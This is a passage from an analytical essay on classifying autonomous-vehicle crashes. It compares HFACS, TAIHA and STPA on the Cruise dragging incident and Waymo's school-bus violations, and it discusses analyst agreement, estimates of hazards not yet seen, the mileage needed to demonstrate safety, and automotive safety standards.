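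| The software recorded a side impact | Missed | Split: design or testing | Captured: wrong process model | Captured: tracking failure |
| The map had the lane's edge mislabelled | Missed, unless somebody's error comes to light | Split: design or maintenance | Captured: wrong process model | Captured: faulty map data |
| The car moved off without waiting for remote staff | Split: organisational process or no category | Captured: design | Captured: pull-over command given wrongly | Missed: the software followed its design |
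| Nobody at Cruise appears to have called the emergency services | Split: decision error or inadequate supervision | Missed by the AI layers | Captured: call not made | Missed |
| Cruise left the dragging out of two crash reports | Split: error or violation | Captured: oversight | Captured: missing feedback to the regulator | Missed |
| **Main remedy** | Better leadership, training and supervision (published: Quinn Emanuel) | Correct the collision response and test it with people low on the ground (published in part: the recall) | Keep the car still until everyone's position is known (published: Koopman) | Improve tracking close to the car (own application) |

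Most of the HFACS entries concern people outside the robotaxi. The remedies resemble Quinn Emanuel's recommendations, which include new leadership, training in what regulators require and a smaller crisis team. These measures alone might help a company report another dragging promptly without helping to prevent it.

HFACS is more useful for decisions that the other methods describe in little detail. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Their decision closely fits the HFACS category "failure to correct a known problem". Koopman also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and thinks Cruise had removed these drivers for business and publicity reasons. An analyst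 could record the removal under organisational influences, but the motive is Koopman's inference.

The missing crash-report details are harder to code because HFACS separates errors from violations by intent. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, which would favour coding them as an error. In November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, which favours a violation. An analyst might therefore have changed the code within a year, even though the crash reports had not changed.

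The difficulty with TAIHA is choosing between the layers. If Cruise never ran a test with a person low on the ground, that would be a testing gap, but the public evidence does not show whether it did. The map error belongs under design if the label was wrong from the start, or under maintenance if the street had since changed.

Cruise's service records show that technicians recalibrated the car's right front camera on the morning of the crash. They confirmed that the problem was solved before noon, and Exponent found no persistent fault relevant to the crash. Coding the camera problem as a maintenance gap would therefore add a cause based only on its timing.

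An analyst using STPA instead asks when it would be unsafe for the car to pull over. One answer is when somebody may be underneath it. The side-impact error and the map error then both explain the same unsafe command. Rismani and colleagues warn that analysts who examine the parts of an AI system in isolation overlook hazards that arise when those parts interact. In this crash, the errors came from different parts of the system and together set the car moving.

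An analyst would also have to record the opposite hazard, that a robotaxi that stays put can block traffic or an ambulance. San Francisco had already seen several such incidents. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. The remedy in the table could therefore bring back a problem that the pull-over was meant to solve.

The entries under Goals, Methods and Failures depend heavily on when the annotator wrote them. The first news stories said that the robotaxi had hit a woman and did not mention the Nissan. Later on 3 October, several outlets repeated Cruise's claim that the car had stopped immediately. On 6 October, Forbes reported the dragging, citing a local politician. An annotator might have recorded a failure to avoid a pedestrian after the first stories, no clear AI failure after the stories repeating Cruise's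 claim, and a failure to recognise a person after the Forbes report.

That last guess would still have been wrong about what caused the dragging, because the software had her position wrong and how it classified her made no difference. Using Exponent's report, published in January 2024, the annotator could have corrected the entry and marked it as "known".

### Would another analyst agree?

The table reflects one set of judgements, so it does not measure agreement between analysts. But the published accounts of this crash show how much informed readers can disagree before they assign any codes. In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent said the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman concluded from the same timeline that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

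Exponent and Koopman partly used different standards. Exponent compared the car with a reasonable human driver, who would have needed longer to react. Koopman expected more of a computer whose makers advertise superior sensors and fast reactions, and criticised Exponent for moving between several standards. An analyst using TAIHA who accepted Cruise's account might record no design gap before the impact, while one who accepted Koopman's would record at least one.

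The remote staff's actions are similarly hard to classify. If they understood that the woman was under the car and still described the crash as minor, an HFACS analyst could record a decision error. If delayed or incomplete video misled them, "technological environment" would be a better code. Clearer category definitions would not settle the choice, because the analysts would disagree about what happened.

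To measure agreement, a researcher could give several analysts the same reports, have them work separately, and compare which facts they select as causes and which category they put each fact in. Giving them a ready-made list of facts, as in the table, would test only the categorization, and agreement would probably look better than in a real investigation.

The percentage of matching codes can also mislead when one category is very common. Suppose two analysts use TAIHA to classify 100 findings, and each puts 80 under design and 20 under testing. They agree on 80 findings. If they had assigned those totals at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

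κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 80% agreement is much less impressive here than it sounds. TAIHA may be prone to this problem because nearly every fault in a car's software can count as a design gap.

Khan and colleagues compared a language model's codes with their own, so their figures do not show whether human analysts agree with one another. An agreement score for HFACS in aviation would not show whether analysts agree about driverless cars either, because aviation coders usually start from a pilot's act, and this crash has no equivalent. TAIHA would need its own test, ideally with cases that could plausibly be assigned to design, testing or maintenance. Two analysts could agree about every human error in such a case and still disagree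 about which layer failed to stop the software's mistake.

### Which differences change the remedy

Some disagreements between the methods would have made little difference to Cruise's cars. Engineers would have to change the same software whether the side-impact error counts as a design gap, a testing gap or a tracking failure. The classification matters more to a manager deciding whether to hire designers or testers, and to anyone comparing many crashes.

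Omitting the software's error entirely matters much more. An HFACS analysis that used only its 19 categories could explain why Cruise misinformed NHTSA, but it would not lead to the recall. An annotator who recorded only technical failures would miss the conduct behind all three fines. Koopman says the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations was arguably its failure to disclose the dragging, rather than the crash itself.

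The recall changed how the software responded after certain collisions, while a general rule against moving until remote staff had checked the scene would also cover errors that engineers had not yet discovered. The rule would depend on those staff having a good view. They connected within five seconds, but the first recording they received showed only three seconds around the collision, and a 14-second video arrived about three minutes later. A safe check might therefore block a lane for several minutes, but when the car may have hit a pedestrian, that is a minor harm compared with a second injury.

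STPA covers all seven facts in the table, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because an analyst who knows how the crash happened can describe almost any fact as a command, a circumstance or missing feedback. The entries are also specific to this car and this street. A regulator comparing 500 crashes would still need a fixed set of categories, and would have to check that different analysts use them the same way.

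## Can past accidents classify failures not yet seen?

Regulators usually sort past crashes into fixed categories to help prevent some future ones. The categories help only if later crashes resemble earlier ones, but a company can change its cars' software overnight. There will be no category for a hazard that has never appeared in the record, and even a categorized hazard can recur after the company tries to fix it, as appears to have happened with Waymo's robotaxis around school buses.

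### Waymo and the stopped school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued down the other side. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about 2 million a week.

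Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month, which the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them clear the way for buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes in which no part breaks, because the fault came from combining a new prediction method with an older feature.

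Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. It knew of no collisions related to the fault, but of 12 traffic citations, the last from 14 November.

The violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year. According to a district letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, five of them happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a total of 24 by the middle of January. These figures imply 14 violations before 5 November and ten in the ten weeks after it, which included the Christmas holidays. Some of the ten may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

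At least one incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

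In a list of incidents, the autumn fault and the January error would both appear as "passed a stopped school bus", but they need different remedies. The November update changed which of two considerations the software put first. It did not help when the car waited correctly, asked for advice and got a wrong answer. NHTSA had asked about this possibility almost six weeks before the incident in Austin. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car pass a stopped bus.

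There may be a third cause. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Either some of the cars had an older fault, or the schools counted a wider range of behaviour than Waymo did.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 cars (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

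That shows that the hazard remained, but the update may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. If half the incidents had fallen in each period, the number per week would have dropped by about 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March.

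In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so that it could compare the rate of violations per encounter before and after the update. Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company with a much broader measure, saying in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, a low overall injury rate does not show that the company has removed a particular fault.

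Waymo may have had the same difficulty with closed roads. When it recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026, NHTSA warned that the software might drive into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The second recall could concern the same fault or a new one with a similar result.

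### Hazards that have left no record

Suppose that a particular hazard arises on average once every 10 million miles, such as a lorry shedding a load of mirrors. A company whose cars have driven 10 million miles might expect to have met it once. But if the hazard is equally likely in every mile, the chance of avoiding it for the whole distance is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

The chance that the hazard is absent from the record is 37%, falling to 14% after 20 million miles and 5% after 30 million.

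One missing hazard of this kind may not matter much, but there could be many. If 100 different hazards each arise once every 10 million miles, a 10-million-mile record will be missing about 37 of them. Together, those 37 arise about once every 270,000 miles, so a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2025, would meet one about seven times a week.

Deaths are rare enough that even a very long record says little about them. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Suppose that a robotaxi company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do no worse. If the cars had exactly that death rate, λ, the chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−λm). The company needs a death-free record so long that this chance is only 5%:

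e^(−λm) = 0.05

m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

At 2 million miles a week, driving the required 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault and its November release was meant to remove it, so the cars ran somewhat different systems in July, September and December. A company that passed the test also wouldn't know which hazards remained. A hazard that causes a death once in a billion miles would have a 76% chance of being absent from the record.

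### Estimating how much is missing

Analysts can estimate how often new kinds of event will turn up, even though they can't tell what the events will be. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, which grew out of their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ categories seen exactly once / all events recorded

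Suppose a company has 200 incident reports in 40 categories, and 12 of those categories contain a single report each. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimated 6% chance that the next report will be of a kind the company has not seen.

Of the 200 reports, 12 are the only ones in their categories. The last report to arrive was the first of its kind only if it was one of these 12. If the reports arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new was 12 in 200. The chance that the next report will be new should be about the same.

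The answer depends on how narrow the categories are. If the company sorted the same 200 reports into TAIHA's four layers, each layer would probably contain many reports, and the estimate would be zero. That would show only that "design" is broad enough to include almost any software fault, not that the company had seen every kind of failure. The January incident in Austin would count as familiar if the category were "passed a stopped school bus", but it might have been the first of its kind if the category were "remote assistant misjudged a bus's signals".

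The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the next report comes from the same mix of events as the earlier ones, but a software update can change that mix. According to Waymo, the school-bus fault began with the August release, so the record of more than 100 million earlier miles could not have contained it. An update can also make the estimate too high by removing the causes of several one-off incidents.

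A new city changes the mix of failures even if the software stays the same. A company that has operated only in Phoenix has no reports about snow, however many miles its cars have driven, so an estimate based on those reports will be too low for Denver. The company could make a separate estimate for each city and software release, but each would be based on few reports. With 20 reports and three categories seen only once each, the estimate is 15%, and one more or one fewer such category would change it by 5 percentage points.

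Reports can also arrive in clusters. If a power cut stops 50 cars at once, the company gains 50 reports of one kind. These reports increase the total and so reduce the estimate, although the company has learned nothing about other hazards.

### Rare events too varied to list

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many unusual events, each unlikely, can add up to a large risk. He objects to the way companies sometimes call a crash an "edge case" to suggest that it was too unusual to matter, as Cruise's chief executive reportedly did after the dragging in San Francisco. He compares the problem of rare events to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly leave out the most important result, the grand prize, because its odds are about 1 in 292 million.

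Many edge cases are new combinations of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A network could be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs and still confuse the two situations. The number of combinations grows so quickly that an analyst could list the features but not every combination. Twenty ordinary features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

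Koopman doubts that companies can solve this just by collecting more data, because they will keep meeting new cases and retraining on a known case may not work. He cites the Austin school district's failed attempt to help Waymo train its cars to handle school buses. He speculates that when one network learns the whole driving task, engineers may struggle to find the data that will change a particular unwanted behavior. The NTSB's account suggests that bad training was not the only problem in Austin.

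He also defines an edge case very broadly, as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake an automated car makes without an equipment defect must involve one. By that definition, the school-bus fault would be an edge case. But Waymo attributes it to a conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way, which more pictures of buses would not necessarily have resolved. A company that blamed every mistake on a shortage of data could overlook faults in its own design.

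Koopman thinks robotaxis will need remote assistants for a long time, because people can often work out what to do in a situation they have never met. For this to be safe, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene well and have the time and means to act. The company also has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare enough, because the car may be unable to detect a wrong answer.

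In Austin, the car did request help when it needed to, and it had stopped, so there was time for a second opinion. A company could require two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that might be a stopped school bus. That would delay some cars behind parked buses, and both assistants could make the same mistake if they saw the same poor image.

### Hindsight and the choice of categories

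Engineers checking a release with 50 features would have 1,225 pairs of features to consider, and most would be harmless together. The recall report on Waymo's cars driving past school buses describes only the pair that went wrong. Once we know about that pair, it seems obvious that a car that clears the way for buses should not do so when it has to wait for one. A reader of many such reports could easily conclude that the engineers had ignored clear warnings, without seeing how many similar pairs caused no trouble.

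Incident records can also make an ordinary condition look like a cause. Suppose staff skipped a safety review before nine of the ten software releases that led to incidents. "Skipped review" would look like an important category. But if they also skipped it before 90 of the 100 releases that caused no incident, skipping it does not distinguish the releases that led to incidents from those that didn't. An incident database contains only the first ten releases. To find out whether the review matters, an investigator would have to examine a sample of uneventful releases too.

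The categories then affect what investigators look for. NHTSA's letter asked Waymo about every incident in which a car passed a school bus, which was sensible for a school-bus investigation. But the faulty logic described in the recall report could also be triggered when the software classified the car as blocking another priority vehicle. A car that moved off at the wrong moment to make way for an ambulance might have much the same fault, and a search for school-bus incidents would miss it if no bus was there. A category based on the mechanism, such as "moves off to clear the way when it should wait", would include both kinds of incident, but it would leave out the January incident, which a category based on the bus would include.

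Equipment can similarly affect how many violations are recorded. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, and the district used the video to report violations to the police. A district without cameras might record none. An analyst who compared the two counts could conclude that Waymo's cars had a special problem in Austin, when the cameras accounted for part of the difference.

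### A list of AI risks checked against fatal accidents

Researchers can also use past accidents to check a list of risks compiled in another way. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, did this at a German institute for occupational safety. They collected risk sources from AI research, then compared their list with studies of quality assurance, draft European rules and work on international standards. By that comparison, the list of technical risks was complete. It included the complexity of a system's task, the difficulty of explaining its decisions and its vulnerability to attack.

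Steimers and Schneider then applied the list to "various fatal accidents in recent years". For each accident, they considered whether a risk assessment based on the list would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. The list did well, but it left out hardware. They added hardware because some of the accidents had involved weaknesses in the physical equipment.

The omission is surprising because engineers worried about hardware failures long before modern AI. Researchers who concentrate on what is new about AI may forget that the software still runs on chips and receives signals from sensors. AI also makes some of these problems worse. A neural network typically needs far more arithmetic and movement of data than conventional software, so a fault in a memory cell may have more chances to affect the result. The graphics processors that run many networks are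 harder to check for memory errors than ordinary processors. Faults in the separate machines usually used for training can also damage the network. However, some studies suggest that redundancy inside a network suppresses part of the effect of brief memory errors, though how much is difficult to predict.

A few real accidents exposed a gap that the literature, the draft rules and the standards had all left, which is good evidence for using accident records to test a list. But these accidents do not show that the corrected list is complete, because Steimers and Schneider changed it to fit them. They would need different accidents to test it again.

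### Looking for hazards before release

Developers can also look for hazards before anyone is hurt, using methods such as STPA. The car industry has standards for this work. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that inflates during normal driving. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a system's abilities fall short or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. It divides driving scenarios into four groups. The examples below illustrate these groups for a robotaxi near a school bus.

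| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The bus stops in clear daylight, and tests have shown that the car waits | A lorry hides the stop arm, and tests have shown that the car may drive on |
| **Unknown** | The bus has unusual markings that nobody has tested, but the car would wait | A planned update would make the car clear the way for a stopped bus, and nobody has noticed |

Developers try to reduce the number of both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. For a known one, they can change the design or keep the car out of such situations, then test again. To find unknown ones, they analyse the system, vary conditions in simulation and drive on real roads. Each discovery turns an unknown scenario into a known one that they must then make safe. Waymo had known since at least October 2025 that school buses were a hazard, but wrong advice from a remote assistant may still have been an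 unknown unsafe scenario in January.

An example from the chipmaker Qualcomm shows how ISO 21448 can identify a hazard that the older standard misses. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain divided highways. The perception software might misclassify a road as one of these highways, and the driver might let go while the car still needs manual steering.

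ISO 26262 rates such hazards by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Abbaspour and colleagues judged that this one could cause severe injuries but that drivers could normally control it. Because the driver remains responsible for a level 2 car, they gave the hazard the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same combination of severity and controllability calls for a further assessment of the remaining risk. To illustrate the procedure, they assumed that the risk was too high and concluded that the car should use different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on a permitted road, so the example does not measure how dangerous the feature is.

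ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adds guidance for the AI models inside such systems and is meant to complement the other two standards. It covers a model's whole life, from choosing training data to monitoring on the road. In 2022, Steimers and Schneider had complained that no rules explained how the established approach to functional safety applied to AI.

The statistical problem remains under these standards. Developers cannot directly measure the size of the group of unknown unsafe scenarios, so they have to infer it from how often they still find new ones. This inference has the same weaknesses as the Good-Turing estimate. ISO 21448 also requires developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, for example no more than a competent human driver would pose. If a company sets this limit for deaths, the 275-million-mile calculation applies again.

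The analysis can also go out of date. An engineer might have examined the clear-the-way feature in July 2025 and correctly found that it did not make cars pass school buses. The August release would have made that finding wrong without any change to the feature itself. Developers have to repeat at least part of the analysis for each release. Passing the tests does not guarantee that a release is safe. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its November update before sending it to the fleet.

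### A test with later crashes

Defenders of categories based on past accidents can point out that most crashes resemble earlier ones. Li, Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted crashes of automated cars into pre-crash scenarios developed over decades of research on human drivers. The scenarios describe how vehicles move, which changes much less than software does. Preventing only the familiar kinds of crash would still save many people from injury.

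The school-bus case is also weaker evidence against categories than it may seem. Because the incidents had a common name, school districts could count them and NHTSA could ask whether they had stopped. Without the category, officials might have treated each one as an isolated mistake. However, a company could wrongly consider the whole category resolved once it has fixed one cause.

Critics can reply that the categories fit past crashes partly because analysts often adjust them to those crashes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, for example, revised their categories as they read the 499 generative AI incidents. That is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy, but the same incidents cannot then show how well it will work on new ones.

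Researchers could settle much of this dispute by publishing a taxonomy with its coding rules and making no further changes to either. Several analysts would then classify every crash that occurred after publication, without seeing one another's codes, and count how many fit a specific category. Crashes that they put under "other" or disagreed on would count as failures of the taxonomy.

Suppose that 188 of the next 200 crashes fit the categories. That is a success rate of 94%, and the true rate probably lies between 90% and 97%. Even if all 200 fit, up to 1.5% of future crashes could fall outside the categories, at 95% confidence. The researchers should also describe each crash that doesn't fit, because one new type of fatal pedestrian crash would matter more than 12 minor collisions in car parks.

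Broad categories would make the test too easy, since nearly every crash fits "design". One safeguard is to assign each category a specific remedy or test in advance, and count a crash as fitting only if that remedy would have addressed it. The January incident would then not fit the category "passed a stopped school bus" with the remedy "put waiting before clearing the way".

The researchers should report separate results for new cities and for crashes soon after major software updates, where critics expect the categories to do worst, and should keep the same reporting threshold throughout. To compare taxonomies with analysis before release, a second team could use STPA to list unsafe actions and their causes before each update, and keep the list sealed until the crashes have been reported. If the taxonomy fitted 94% of crashes in familiar cities but only 70% in new ones, while the STPA list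 covered 85% in both, a company planning to expand would have good reason to prefer STPA in new cities. If the taxonomy did equally well in both, the critics would have to explain why crashes they expected to be new fitted the existing categories.
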